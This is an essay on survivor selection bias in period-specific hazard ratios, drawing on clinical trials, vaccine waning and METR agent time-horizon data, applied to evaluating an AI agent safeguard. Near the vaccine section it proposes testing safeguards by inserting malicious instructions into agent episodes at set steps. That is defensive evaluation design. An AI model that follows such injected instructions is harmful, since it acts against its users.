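Ying and Xu reply to Aalen and colleagues' collider graph with a *single-world intervention graph*, which shows what would happen if everyone received one particular treatment. Their argument applies to the safeguard as follows.

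1. Take the original graph, in which the arm and the task's frailty both have arrows to survival.
2. Split the arm into two nodes. One is the assignment the task actually received. The other is a fixed setting, such as "safeguard on", and all the arrows that used to leave the arm now leave this setting.
3. Relabel survival as survival under that setting. The actual assignment no longer has an arrow to it, so survival is no longer a collider between assignment and frailty.
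4. Among tasks that would survive under the setting, assignment and frailty are therefore independent.
5. Conclude that treated and untreated survivors are exchangeable, meaning alike on average, and that the hazard ratio compares like with like.

The first four steps are sound. We can check the fifth by comparing the tasks that would still be running at the start of block 6 if every task had the safeguard with those that would still be running if none did.

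| Hypothetical world | Tasks actually assigned the safeguard | Tasks actually assigned no safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard on every task | 475 ordinary, 164 tempting | 475 ordinary, 164 tempting |
| Safeguard on no task | 452 ordinary, 39 tempting | 452 ordinary, 39 tempting |

The two cells in each row do match, as stated in step 4. But the evaluator observes only the top left and bottom right cells, and the hazard ratio compares those two. For them to match, the rows would have to match each other, and no step in the argument shows that they do. Each graph describes only one setting, so a second graph would establish independence within the other setting but would not show that the two rows match.

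Step 4 does establish that the observed hazard in each arm is a fair estimate of the hazard the whole pool would have under that setting. This is the functional argument again, which was already sound without the graph. Ying and Xu themselves say, in discussing Rubin's definition, that the two sets of survivors cannot be identical unless the treatment has no effect on anyone.

### What is agreed and what is not

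Bartlett and colleagues interpret a period-specific hazard ratio in a way that both sides can accept. It is the factor by which the hazard among survivors would change if the whole population received one treatment instead of the other. The two sets of survivors generally differ in their underlying risk. In the abstract of their January 2026 preprint, they write that hazard ratios "retain a valid causal interpretation". In the abstract of the version published that October, they omit this claim and say only that other measures may be preferable.

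Magirr, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier argued that excluding the hazard ratio from causal effects is a technicality. He points out that other established causal effects can also look favourable without any real protection. For example, a safeguard that makes an agent give up early will lower the cumulative incidence of harm, and that reduction is generally considered causal even if the safeguard makes no individual step safer.

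This is a fair objection to the critics' vocabulary, but an evaluator can't use the two measures in the same way. The cumulative incidence gives the harm to expect across the whole pool under each setting, which is what someone choosing a setting needs. A block 6 ratio of 1.17 doesn't show which setting is safer, since the safeguarded arm has had less cumulative harm at every point. It also doesn't show how the safeguard affects the tasks still running.

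Researchers have not resolved whether a change in the hazard ratio over time reflects a change in the effect on the same units. Ying and Xu cite studies that estimated the effectiveness of Covid-19 vaccines month by month from hazard ratios. An apparent decline in effectiveness in such a study may be real, but some of it could also be selection, because unvaccinated people at high risk tend to catch the disease early and leave the risk set. Robins' definition allows each monthly ratio to be called causal, but this does not help to separate the two explanations.

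### A hazard ratio among units that would survive either way

Martinussen and colleagues define a *causal hazard ratio* that meets Rubin's requirement, because its numerator and denominator refer to the same units. It covers only the units that would survive to time *t* both with and without treatment, and divides their hazard at *t* with treatment by their hazard at *t* without it. Statisticians call such a group a *principal stratum*, because it depends on what would happen to each unit in both cases.

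Nobody can observe which episodes would survive both with and without the safeguard. An episode that ran with the safeguard and lasted five blocks might or might not have lasted that long without it. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains that randomisation shows how many units would survive under each treatment, but not how the two outcomes pair up within units.

The pairing matters a great deal. With one run per task, at least three values of the causal hazard ratio in block 6 of the worked example fit the same counts:

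- If all tasks are alike and a task's two outcomes are unrelated, it is 1.17, the same as the observed ratio.
- If there are ordinary and tempting tasks, and a task's two outcomes are unrelated apart from its type, it is 0.50.
- If tasks of each type would fail in the same order with and without the safeguard, it is zero. Every task that fails in block 6 with the safeguard would have failed sooner without it, so none of those failures belongs to the group.

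Even a known causal hazard ratio could mislead. At any given time, it covers only units that would have survived until then whichever treatment they received. This group shrinks over time, so the ratio can change because the group's members change. *Revisiting Hazard Ratios*, a 2025 paper, describes a case where the causal hazard ratio is above 1 although survival is better with treatment at every later time. This can happen because the group excludes units that would have survived under only one of the treatments.

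Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, objected to this kind of reasoning on the more basic ground that nobody can observe both outcomes for one unit, or test assumptions about how they relate. Placing a patient in the group of people who would survive either way means supposing that the patient's fate under each treatment is already fixed. Dawid called groups of this kind "a fundamental use of fatalism", in a passage that Ying and Xu quote. Pearl (2000), in *Comment*, a reply to Dawid, admitted that pairing outcomes in this way looks "horridly fatalistic" when the unit is a person.

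The objection is especially strong for AI agents. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same agent can fail a task in one run and pass it in the next. In the worked example, a tempting task gets through five blocks 8% of the time without the safeguard and 33% of the time with it, so we can't classify any tempting task as one that "would survive".

With agents, an evaluator can also avoid the problem by running every task once in each arm and keeping the tasks on which both runs reached block 6. The evaluator then observes which tasks belong to the group. Separate runs are independent given the task, provided that they share no memory or environment. Martinussen and colleagues dismiss the equivalent assumption for patients as untestable and biologically implausible. In the worked example, about 443 of 1,000 tasks would remain, with hazards of 1.55% and 3.09%,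 and the ratio would be 0.50. Those hazards amount to only about 7 and 14 failures, so the evaluator would need many more than 1,000 tasks for a precise estimate.

### Sensitivity analysis

When each unit has only one run, the alternative is to assume something about the pairing and see how much the answer depends on it. Martinussen and colleagues first assume that treatment never makes any unit fail sooner. The survivors in the treated arm then consist of units that would have survived anyway and units that the treatment rescued. If *π* is the share that would have survived anyway, and *k* is the hazard of the rescued units under treatment divided by that of the others,

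observed ratio = causal ratio × [π + k(1 − π)].

The share *π* is the ratio of the two survival curves, which at the start of block 6 is 490.8/639.3, or 0.77. The factor *k* is unknown. The causal ratio is 1.17 if *k* is 1 and 0.61 if *k* is 5, and it is below 1 for any *k* above about 1.7. An evaluator who finds it plausible that rescued tasks are at least twice as dangerous as the rest therefore has no grounds for saying that the safeguard has become harmful.

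*Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) calls the starting assumption a strong condition, because it means that treatment cannot cause any deaths. A safeguard could easily violate it, for example by blocking a harmless action and pushing the agent towards a riskier one.

Axelrod and Nevo (2022), in *A sensitivity analysis approach for the causal hazard ratio*, drop that assumption and model frailty instead. They suppose that frailty multiplies the hazard, that it follows a known type of distribution with mean 1 and variance *v*, and that a unit's two failure times are independent once its frailty is fixed. They stress that this is a working model and that no such frailty need exist. With gamma frailty the correction is simple, because the mean frailty of the survivors in an arm equals *S(t)* raised to the power *v*. Dividing out the imbalance gives

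causal ratio = observed ratio × (S₀(t) / S₁(t))^v.

Everything on the right except *v* comes from the data, so the analyst computes the causal ratio for a range of values of *v*. To choose the range, Axelrod and Nevo translate *v* into Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two outcomes agree in how they rank units. Tau is 0 for unrelated outcomes and 1 for identical rankings, and under gamma frailty it equals *v*/(*v* + 2). Martinussen and colleagues took tau values of 0.1 and 0.2 from the lifespans of fraternal and identical Danish twins, and added 0.3 as a stronger case. In a kidney cancer trial with an overall hazard ratio of 0.75, all three values gave a causal ratio below 0.75 that fell over time.

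These three values change the observed 1.17 in block 6 to about 1.10, 1.03 and 0.93, and a tau of 0.5 changes it to 0.69. So the sign of the apparent effect depends on tau, which an evaluator can't estimate from a trial with one run per task. An evaluator who runs tasks in both arms can estimate tau from the pairs of runs instead of using a value estimated from twins.

The type of frailty distribution can matter too. Axelrod and Nevo expect it to make little difference, and in their two medical datasets it did not change the conclusions. But in the worked example, the frailty has a variance of about 0.82 when rescaled to a mean of 1. Putting the correct variance into the gamma formula gives a causal ratio of 0.94, when the true ratio is 0.50. With only two very different kinds of task, the gamma model badly understates the selection by block 6. Agent benchmarks that mix trapped and harmless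 tasks are likely to have this problem.

One of Axelrod and Nevo's datasets comes from a trial that compared immunotherapy with chemotherapy in 625 patients with advanced urothelial cancer. The hazard ratio for immunotherapy was 1.34 in the first four months, 1.09 in the next four and 0.71 in the last four, and only the last differed clearly from 1. Immunotherapy looks as if it starts to work late, but if its patients really did die faster at first, those who survived were hardier than the survivors on chemotherapy, and correcting for this selection raises the 0.71.

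Martinussen and colleagues think changing the trial design is better than any of these corrections. They imagine an implanted device, such as a pacemaker, that gradually wears out. A trial that randomises patients only once and never records whether the device is still running is unlikely to reveal when it stopped. They propose randomising again by switching some treated patients to the control arm at set times. An evaluator could likewise turn the safeguard off at the start of block 6 for a random half of the 639 episodes still running with it. Both halves would contain the same mix of tasks on average, so the hazard ratio between them in block 6 would be 0.50.

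## How large the bias is in simulations and clinical trials

The bias is easy to see in the worked example because half of the tasks are twenty times as dangerous as the rest, and about half of the unsafeguarded episodes fail within six blocks. Statisticians agree that the hazard ratio drifts under those conditions, but disagree about how often real data come close to them. The clinical evidence so far suggests that most trials do not.

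### The simulation grid

In *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, Abrahamowicz and colleagues simulated ten-year randomised trials with 4,000 or 16,000 participants. The treatment was harmful and multiplied every participant's hazard by the same factor, usually 2, throughout the trial. Participants also differed in an unmeasured susceptibility, which in most scenarios was either present or absent, like a genetic mutation. The team generated 1,000 trials for each scenario, then fitted one Cox model to each full trial and a separate one to each year's survivors. None of the models included susceptibility.

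They report bias as a percentage of the logarithm of the true hazard ratio. A bias of 100% makes a true ratio of 2 look like 1, and a larger bias makes the harmful treatment look protective. The table converts some of their results back into hazard ratios. The "frailty ratio" is the hazard of susceptible participants divided by the hazard of the others. The last column gives the worst of the results they list for years 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

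| Frailty ratio | Share susceptible | Share with an event | Overall bias | Overall ratio (true value 2) | Worst yearly ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 49% | 17.8% | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 50% | 57% | 38.2% | 1.53 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 50% | 62% | 58.3% | 1.34 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 10% | 32% | 17.1% | 1.78 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 27% | 5.0% | 1.93 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 50% | 14% | 6.0% | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 10% | 13% | 12.0% | 1.84 | 1.77 |

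With a frailty ratio of 5, the estimated hazard ratio is too low, but not by enough to mislead anyone about whether the treatment does harm. The average yearly hazard ratio falls below 1 only when the frailty ratio reaches 20 or 25. A frailty ratio of 20, which the table omits, is closest to the worked example and gives an average hazard ratio of about 0.96 in year 6. When fewer than 15% of participants had an event, the bias did not exceed 18% in any year, even with a frailty ratio of 10.

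Abrahamowicz and colleagues conclude that bias generally falls as susceptibility becomes rarer. The rows of the table with similar baseline risk fit this pattern, but the last two rows show the opposite. In their supplement, they test this directly by fixing the share of participants who have an event. When 35% have an event, the overall bias is 17.4% if a tenth of participants are susceptible and 3.2% if nine tenths are. When 85% have an event, the order reverses, and the bias is 9.5% with a tenth susceptible and 21.1% with nine tenths. When few people have events, a small susceptible group loses a large share of its members, while a large one barely changes. When most people have events, a small susceptible group has already gone from both arms.

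When susceptibility was instead normally distributed, the biases were generally smaller. No yearly bias exceeded 47%, even when an increase of one standard deviation in susceptibility tripled the hazard.

Some yearly hazard ratios fall below 1 by chance alone. In one scenario with a true ratio of 1.3, a frailty ratio of 10 and 16,000 participants, 30% of the simulated trials had a ratio below 1 in year 10. The whole confidence interval was below 1 in under 1% of the trials. Even without any susceptibility, about a tenth of the trials with 4,000 participants had a ratio below 1 in any given year.

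The team concludes from results like these that the bias is unlikely to produce convincing evidence of a reversal even under extreme assumptions. That conclusion is too strong, because they ran these extra checks only for a frailty ratio of 10, and their own averages cross 1 at ratios of 20 and 25. They dismiss ratios of 15 or more because epidemiologists almost never report such a strong risk factor. But frailty combines everything the investigators did not measure, so it can vary more than any single risk factor.

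*Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates* (Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda, 2026) measures the bias relative to sampling error. It simulates trials of 1,000 people, about half of whom had an event, with a treatment that multiplied every hazard by 0.55. The fitted model left out a normally distributed risk factor. When that factor was weak, the bias was 14% of a standard error, and 94.1% of the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. When one standard deviation of the factor multiplied the hazard by 2.7, the bias grew to 178% of a standard error, and only 59.3% of the intervals did. With about 500 events per trial, a bias that large would make a true ratio of 0.55 look like roughly 0.64.

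This matters for anyone who can easily collect more data. Ten times as many people would shrink the confidence interval to about a third of its width without reducing the bias, so hardly any intervals would contain the true effect.

Abrahamowicz and colleagues also tested whether an analyst can distinguish a real change in the effect from this kind of drift. In one series, they simulated kidney transplants, which raise the risk of death at first and lower it later. A test for a changing hazard ratio detected the real change in every sample. When the effect stayed constant and half of the patients had ten times the hazard of the rest, the test signalled a change in 8.7% of samples, not far above the 5% expected by chance. In a smaller series modelled on an aspirin trial, the test detected the real change in 37% of samples and signalled a change in 12.4% when the effect was constant.

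They take this as evidence that flexible models can reliably tell the two apart in large datasets. A simpler explanation is that only about a tenth of the simulated transplant patients died, so there was little drift to detect. If there had been more drift, the test would have flagged it as a change, because the test can't distinguish between causes of drift.

### The hormone trial

The standard real example is the Women's Health Initiative trial of combined hormone therapy, reported in *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003). The investigators randomly assigned 16,608 postmenopausal women aged 50 to 79 to estrogen plus progestin or a placebo. The monitoring board recommended stopping the trial after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up because the overall risks exceeded the benefits. By the final count, 188 of the 8,506 women assigned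 hormones and 147 of the 8,102 assigned placebo had had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease. The overall hazard ratio was 1.24 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.54).

The hazard ratio was 1.81 in the first year and about 0.70 after year six. Taken literally, these figures mean that hormones harm the heart at first and protect it later. In the 2010 commentary, Hernán suggested instead that the therapy could be harmful throughout, and that the ratio could fall because the hormone group loses susceptible women early. He did not calculate how much women's susceptibility would have to vary to produce a fall this large.

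The yearly estimates are also imprecise. The interval is 1.09 to 3.01 for the first year and 0.42 to 1.14 for the last period, which includes no effect and even slight harm. The two estimates differ by about 2.6 standard errors. That would be strong evidence of a change if somebody had picked the periods in advance, but it is weaker when people single them out because their estimates look so different.

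Abrahamowicz and colleagues designed a second set of simulations to match this trial, with 16,600 women, a constant true hazard ratio of 1.81, and 335 events, about 65 of them in the last period. They varied the susceptibility. With a frailty ratio of 25, only one of 6,000 simulated trials gave an overall hazard ratio as low as 1.24, and none gave a last-period ratio as low as 0.70. The results were most favourable to Hernán's reading when susceptibility was highly skewed and each standard deviation quadrupled the hazard. In that case, 9.6% of trials gave an overall ratio as low as 1.24, and 0.5% gave a last-period ratio below 0.70.

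These simulations are strong evidence against a constant ratio of 1.81 combined with the kinds of susceptibility simulated. They do not test a lower constant ratio such as 1.4, which is also well inside the interval for the first year. If the ratio were that low, chance and a little selection would need to explain a smaller gap between it and the later estimates.

Of the women assigned hormones, 42% also stopped taking their pills, as did 38% of those assigned placebo. Abrahamowicz and colleagues simulated this by removing susceptibility and letting 6% of the treated women stop each year. The ratio then fell much more clearly than it had with a very strong susceptibility. This decline reflects a real drop in hormone exposure over time among the women assigned hormones, not selection bias. Stopping also can't take the ratio below 1. If 42% of the hormone group have stopped and the others still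 have 1.81 times the placebo hazard, the group as a whole has about 1.47 times the placebo hazard.

When Manson and colleagues stopped counting a woman's events six months after she quit taking her pills or started taking hormones outside the trial, the overall ratio rose from 1.24 to 1.50. They warn that such analyses are limited because women who stop may differ in their risk from those who continue.

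### How many women could have had a heart attack

Stensrud, Valberg and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Selection Bias by Causal Frailty Models*, produced a similar decline from a harmful treatment. They argue that causal graphs can reveal selection bias but not how much it matters, which simple frailty models can show. In their simulation of the hormone trial, 97% of women have no risk of a heart attack during follow-up, and the hazards of the other 3% vary widely. The treatment's effect also varies between women, with an average ratio of 1.81.

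Abrahamowicz and colleagues reconstruct this simulation in their supplement and change one assumption, giving the 97% a 1% chance of an event over seven years.

| Risk of the other 97% | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.78 | 1.38 | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 1% over seven years | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.35 |

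The reversal disappears in the second row. When Abrahamowicz and colleagues kept the original assumption but analysed only the 3% of women who could have an event, the ratio fell to 1.24 by year 7 but also stayed above 1.

They have a good case against assigning zero risk to 97% of women. Standard risk scores give every woman past menopause some chance of a cardiovascular event within ten years, and 4.4% of the women in the trial already had a history of heart disease, stroke or a temporary interruption of blood flow to the brain. The supplement calls it "logically impossible" for 97% of women to be immune given that history. "Very implausible" would be more accurate, since the model could count some women with that history as immune.

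However, a 1% risk is large compared with the overall event rate. At the placebo group's rate of 33 cases per 10,000 woman-years, about 2.3% of women would have an event in seven years. A 1% risk among 97% of them would account for over two fifths of those events, so the second row assumes that a large share of heart attacks happen to women at low risk. With a background risk of 0.1%, the result would presumably be much closer to the first row. The dispute is about how concentrated heart attacks are among high-risk women, and neither simulation establishes that.

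Some other evidence favours a real change. I.M. Matters' *Combination hormones for menopause don't reduce CHD risk* (2010) summarises a reanalysis that estimated the effect of taking the hormones continuously. The hazard ratio was 2.36 over the first two years and 1.69 over the first eight. Among women who had started within ten years of menopause, the estimated survival curves crossed at about six years, with an interval from two to ten years. The eight-year hazard ratio for these women was 0.64, with an interval from 0.21 to 1.99. A definite crossing would rule out Hernán's reading for them, but these estimates are too uncertain to establish one.

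*Postmenopausal Hormone Use and Secondary Prevention of Coronary Events*, by Grodstein, Manson and Stampfer, describes an earlier trial in women who already had heart disease, which also found more events in the first year and then a decrease. The repeated pattern makes chance a less likely explanation, but selection would produce it in both trials too. The commentary *Point* adds that the same hormones produced no such reversal for blood clots, stroke or cancer. For breast cancer, the ratio seemed to rise with time. These other outcomes tell us little about heart disease, though, because women susceptible to one illness may not be susceptible to another.

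Selection probably explains only part of the fall from 1.81 to 0.70. Women stopping treatment, chance and perhaps a real biological change seem to account for the rest. So the trial is a poor example of a harmful treatment that looks protective only because of selection.

### Looking for the bias in 27 trials

Strobel's doctoral thesis, *Uncovering hidden influences* (2025), includes a larger search for the bias in real data. This 2023 study, written with Andreas Wienke and Oliver Kuss, reanalysed 27 randomised trials with over 1,000 patients each. About three quarters of the trials concerned heart disease and related conditions. The outcome was always death from any cause, which avoids competing events.

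The method, which they call Dynamic Landmarking, works as follows.

1. Sort the patients by how long they were under observation.
2. Fit a Cox model with treatment as its only variable.
3. Delete the ten patients with the shortest observation times, whether they died or dropped out, and restart the clock at the last deleted patient's time.
4. Fit the model again, and repeat until too few deaths remain.

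If selection distorts the ratio, the estimate should shift steadily as the early patients are removed from the analysis. At each step, Strobel also checked whether the two arms still had similar ages and proportions of women, because age and sex predict death.

Most estimates from 18,095 Cox models showed only random fluctuation, and the arms rarely became unbalanced in age or sex. The study concludes that hazard ratios "can be safely used" in randomised trials as far as this bias is concerned. This is useful for people who run similar trials, but the result reflects the properties of these trials more than those of hazard ratios in general.

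First, a treatment with a small effect causes little selection, however much the patients differ. Suppose a treatment cuts every hazard by 15%, and frailty follows a gamma distribution with variance 1. By the time 15% of the control patients have died, the formula from the derivation gives a hazard ratio of 0.87 instead of 0.85, a shift too small to see in a fluctuating line. Strobel found in simulations that the method needs a true ratio of about 2 or more to show a clear trend, and cites a review in which only about 3% of trials had an effect as large as 2.7.

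Death rates were also low, ending under 20% in almost three quarters of the trials and above 30% in only five. Age and sex were the only risk factors available in every trial, and they were mostly weak ones, so the balance check could easily have missed an imbalance in a more important factor. The researchers judged the trends by eye. A real change in the treatment's effect could also have hidden some selection by moving the hazard ratio in the opposite direction.

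Strobel also suggests that the result arose because trial patients are unusually alike. A review of 305 trials found that over half of them excluded at least 75% of patients. The thesis also reports that frailty models fitted to the 27 trials usually gave a variance close to zero. This supports the explanation less than it seems to, because each patient can die only once. Such a model can therefore detect frailty only through a changing hazard ratio, and the study had already found that the ratios hardly changed.

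Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda reanalysed a trial with more events, which tested extended hormone treatment in 1,116 men with prostate cancer. Of these men, 51% relapsed or died. An ordinary Cox model gave a hazard ratio of 0.84 and a frailty model gave 0.79. If the frailty model is right, the Cox model understated the benefit, but not by enough to change conclusions about the treatment.

Some trials show a treatment effect that grows with time. In a lung cancer trial with 582 patients, immunotherapy was no better than chemotherapy for the first six months and clearly better later. Abrahamowicz and colleagues say unmeasured susceptibility cannot cause this pattern, because it pulls the hazard ratio towards 1. That is true if the treatment has the same effect on everyone, but Post and colleagues showed that selection can also make an effect appear to grow when the effect varies between people.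 This is a serious possibility here, because immunotherapy works very well for some patients and hardly at all for others.

### Vaccines that seem to wear off

Health authorities base vaccination schedules on how the ratio changes over time. If protection fades, people need boosters, and the best time for a flu vaccination is shortly before the flu season. Researchers usually measure protection as *vaccine efficacy*, which is one minus the ratio of infection risks in the two arms during a given period. Later periods include only people who have not yet been infected, so efficacy over time has the same selection bias as a period-specific hazard ratio.

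Janvin and Stensrud (2024), in *Quantification of vaccine waning as a challenge effect*, examine the trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine, which gave 22,085 people the vaccine and 22,080 a placebo. Efficacy was 91.7% (confidence interval 79.6% to 97.4%) between day 11 after the first dose and the second dose, and 83.7% (74.7% to 89.9%) from four months after the second dose. The vaccinated group's risk relative to the placebo group therefore roughly doubled, from 0.083 to 0.163. Fading protection or selection could explain this rise, and because the confidence intervals overlap, chance may also have contributed.

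A rough calculation suggests that selection alone is unlikely to explain the rise in the ratio. If 5% of the placebo group had caught the disease before the later period began, and the true ratio stayed at 0.083, gamma frailty would need a variance of about 15 to raise the observed ratio to 0.163. The variance in the worked example is 0.82. Infection risk does vary greatly with work and household, but a variance of 15 means that a small minority carries most of the risk.

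Janvin and Stensrud propose a different measure, the *challenge effect*, which avoids the comparison of survivors. They imagine an experiment in which investigators give people a vaccine or a placebo, isolate them completely until period *k*, and then expose them all to the same dose of virus. The challenge effect in period *k* is

1 − (share of the vaccinated infected after exposure in period k) / (share of the placebo group infected after exposure in period k).

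Isolation prevents early infection, so everyone who started is still in the comparison. Janvin and Stensrud define waning as a fall in the challenge effect from one period to the next. Ordinary efficacy can fall when the challenge effect does not, and vice versa. The two measures agree in the first period, as *Can we detect treatment effect waning from time-to-event data?* (2025) points out, but generally differ afterwards if unobserved factors affect infection in more than one period.

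Deliberately infecting people is often unethical, and an ordinary trial does not show what would have happened to those infected early if they had spent that time in isolation. Janvin and Stensrud therefore calculate upper and lower bounds on the challenge effect from ordinary trial data. They assume that nobody becomes infected without exposure, that the vaccine does not change how much exposure people have, and that the imagined exposure resembles the exposures people actually had. The second assumption is plausible when people don't know which injection they received. For the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, their estimates suggest that protection did wane from two months after the second dose.

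Such bounds can be too wide to be useful. *A simple and powerful test of vaccine waning* (2025) therefore tests only whether any waning occurred, without estimating how much. The test needs only the summary figures of a standard trial. It can still be inconclusive because vaccine trials often end their blinded phase as soon as they have shown early efficacy.

For AI agents, an evaluator can run the challenge experiment by starting with harmless tasks and inserting a malicious instruction at step 5 in some episodes and at step 55 in others, with and without the safeguard. If few episodes fail before the instruction appears, both arms still contain nearly the same mix of tasks at that point. If the safeguard works equally well at both steps, the ratio would then be the same at both. The inserted instructions need to resemble those the agent would encounter in normal use, and the episodes have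 to be long enough to reach step 55.

### Where agent evaluations would fall

The clinical results may not apply to agents. Trials enroll similar patients, test treatments with modest effects and have few deaths, while benchmark designers often mix easy and hard tasks on purpose. The rule that the bias stays small when under 15% of units fail is especially risky to apply to agents, because the simulations behind it only used frailty ratios up to 10 at those failure rates.

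The table below applies the arithmetic of the worked example to six evaluations. In each, the safeguard multiplies every task's hazard by the same constant in every block. The last column shows the ratio an evaluator would see in block 6.

| Hazard per block without the safeguard | True ratio | Episodes failing in six blocks, no safeguard | Dangerous tasks lost before block 6, no safeguard | Observed ratio, block 6 |
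|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on half of the tasks, 1% on the rest | 0.50 | 16% | 23% | 0.52 |
| 10% on a tenth of the tasks, 1% on the rest | 0.50 | 10% | 41% | 0.55 |
| 4% on a twentieth of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 0.50 | 1% | 18% | 0.55 |
| 40% on half of the tasks, 2% on the rest | 0.50 | 53% | 92% | 1.17 |
| The same tasks with a weaker safeguard | 0.90 | 53% | 92% | 1.08 |
| 40% on a twentieth of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 0.50 | 5% | 92% | 2.08 |

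As before, the bias can be large even when the overall failure rate is low. In the last row, only 5% of episodes fail, yet a safeguard that halves every episode's hazard appears to double the hazard. This row assumes that most episodes cannot fail, much as the earlier example assumed that 97% of women cannot have a heart attack. The assumption is hard to believe about women but ordinary for a test suite with few traps.

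The share of dangerous tasks that have already failed is a much better guide to the size of the bias. In the first three rows, most of the dangerous tasks are still running at block 6 even without the safeguard, and the observed ratio is close to the true one. In the other three rows, nearly all the dangerous tasks in the unsafeguarded arm have failed by then. A weaker safeguard makes the observed ratio drift less, but the ratio starts closer to 1, so a smaller drift is enough to carry it past 1.

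The log doesn't show this share, but an evaluator can get a good estimate by rerunning the tasks on which the unsafeguarded agent failed. In the first three rows, 22% to 25% of those tasks would fail again within six blocks. In the worked example 86% would, compared with 53% of all tasks, and in the last row 95% would, compared with 5% of all tasks. The evaluator should worry when the failed tasks nearly always fail again but the average task is much less likely to fail.

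Longer episodes increase the bias, because more of the dangerous tasks fail before the later periods begin. Analysing each type of task separately reduces the bias if the types capture most of how much danger varies between tasks.

Whether an evaluator would notice the higher failure rate with the safeguard depends on the number of episodes. With 1,000 episodes per arm, the evaluation in the last row would have on average 1.6 failures in block 6 without the safeguard and 3.3 with it, too few to support a conclusion. A company with a million logged episodes per arm would have about 1,600 and 3,300 failures, which would give a narrow confidence interval around a biased estimate.

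## Benchmark scores and the apparent fall in agents' failure rate

The bias is large only when agents fail much more often on some tasks than on others, which the examples so far have assumed. The best public evidence of these differences comes from METR's time-horizon data, which cover whether agents complete software tasks. In 2026, the same data led to an argument over whether agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

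### How METR builds the curve

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures human times by paying skilled professionals to attempt the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task typically has about four attempts, and that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Such estimates are most common for long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have a measured human time.

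Each agent then attempts every task several times, and an automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to each agent's results. With a little rearrangement it is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time (its 50% time horizon), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). In METR's original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

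The curve looks like a survival curve because it falls from near 1 towards 0 along an axis marked in minutes, but the data behind it differ from the evaluator's safety log in several ways. A failure here is a task the agent did not complete, and the agent need not have done any harm. The scorer looks only at the end of a run, so the time at which the run went wrong is unknown. Each task has only one length, so METR cannot follow a risk set through time. The minutes measure how long the task takes a person, not the agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty and notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

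### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents have a constant hazard rate, which means that doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task. Under this model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that is 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error of the measured 15 minutes. The model also needs only one parameter, compared with two for METR's curve.

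People did not fit the constant-hazard model. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord wrote that a constant hazard would give 6.25% at 12 hours, but he got that figure by halving the success rate each time the task length doubled. A constant hazard halves it every 1.5 hours, which gives 0.4%, so people departed from the model much more than Ord thought. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human curve might average over people of different ability.

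In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where *s* sets the time scale. Its hazard is proportional to *t*^(k − 1), so it is constant if the shape *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every agent. They clustered around 0.6, with about 0.37 for humans. If a shape of 0.6 described what happens inside a task, the hazard at minute 60 would be about a fifth of the hazard at minute 1.

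These fits changed Ord's mind. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) concludes that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Ord was persuaded because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every agent. The better fit alone was not enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The data do not favour the Weibull over METR's log-logistic curve. Ord reports that the log-logistic fits slightly better, although the two differ widely at high reliability, where the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. When METR tested many curves on task families that it had left out of the fitting, the Weibull and most of the logistic versions did about equally well. The choice of curve matters little for the dispute, because METR's curve also has a falling hazard when read as a survival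 curve with β no greater than 1. With β = 1, the hazard is 1/(*h* + *t*), which has halved by the time *t* reaches the horizon *h*.

Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, which probably explains some of the low Weibull shape parameter. METR found that such failures flatten its entire fitted logistic curve. When it altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the curve became much steeper and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Failures on short tasks should flatten a Weibull curve too.

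### A mixture of constant hazards

Zhao replied in November 2026 that the curve can have a falling hazard even if every task has a constant one. Take an agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 1. Suppose each task has its own hazard λ per human minute, which stays the same throughout the task, so the agent completes a task of length *t* with probability exp(−λ*t*). Suppose also that λ varies between tasks, in the same way at every length, following an exponential distribution with mean 1/60. The average success rate on tasks of length *t* is then

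S(t) = ∫ 60 exp(−60λ) × exp(−λt) dλ = 60 / (60 + t) = 1 / (1 + t/60),

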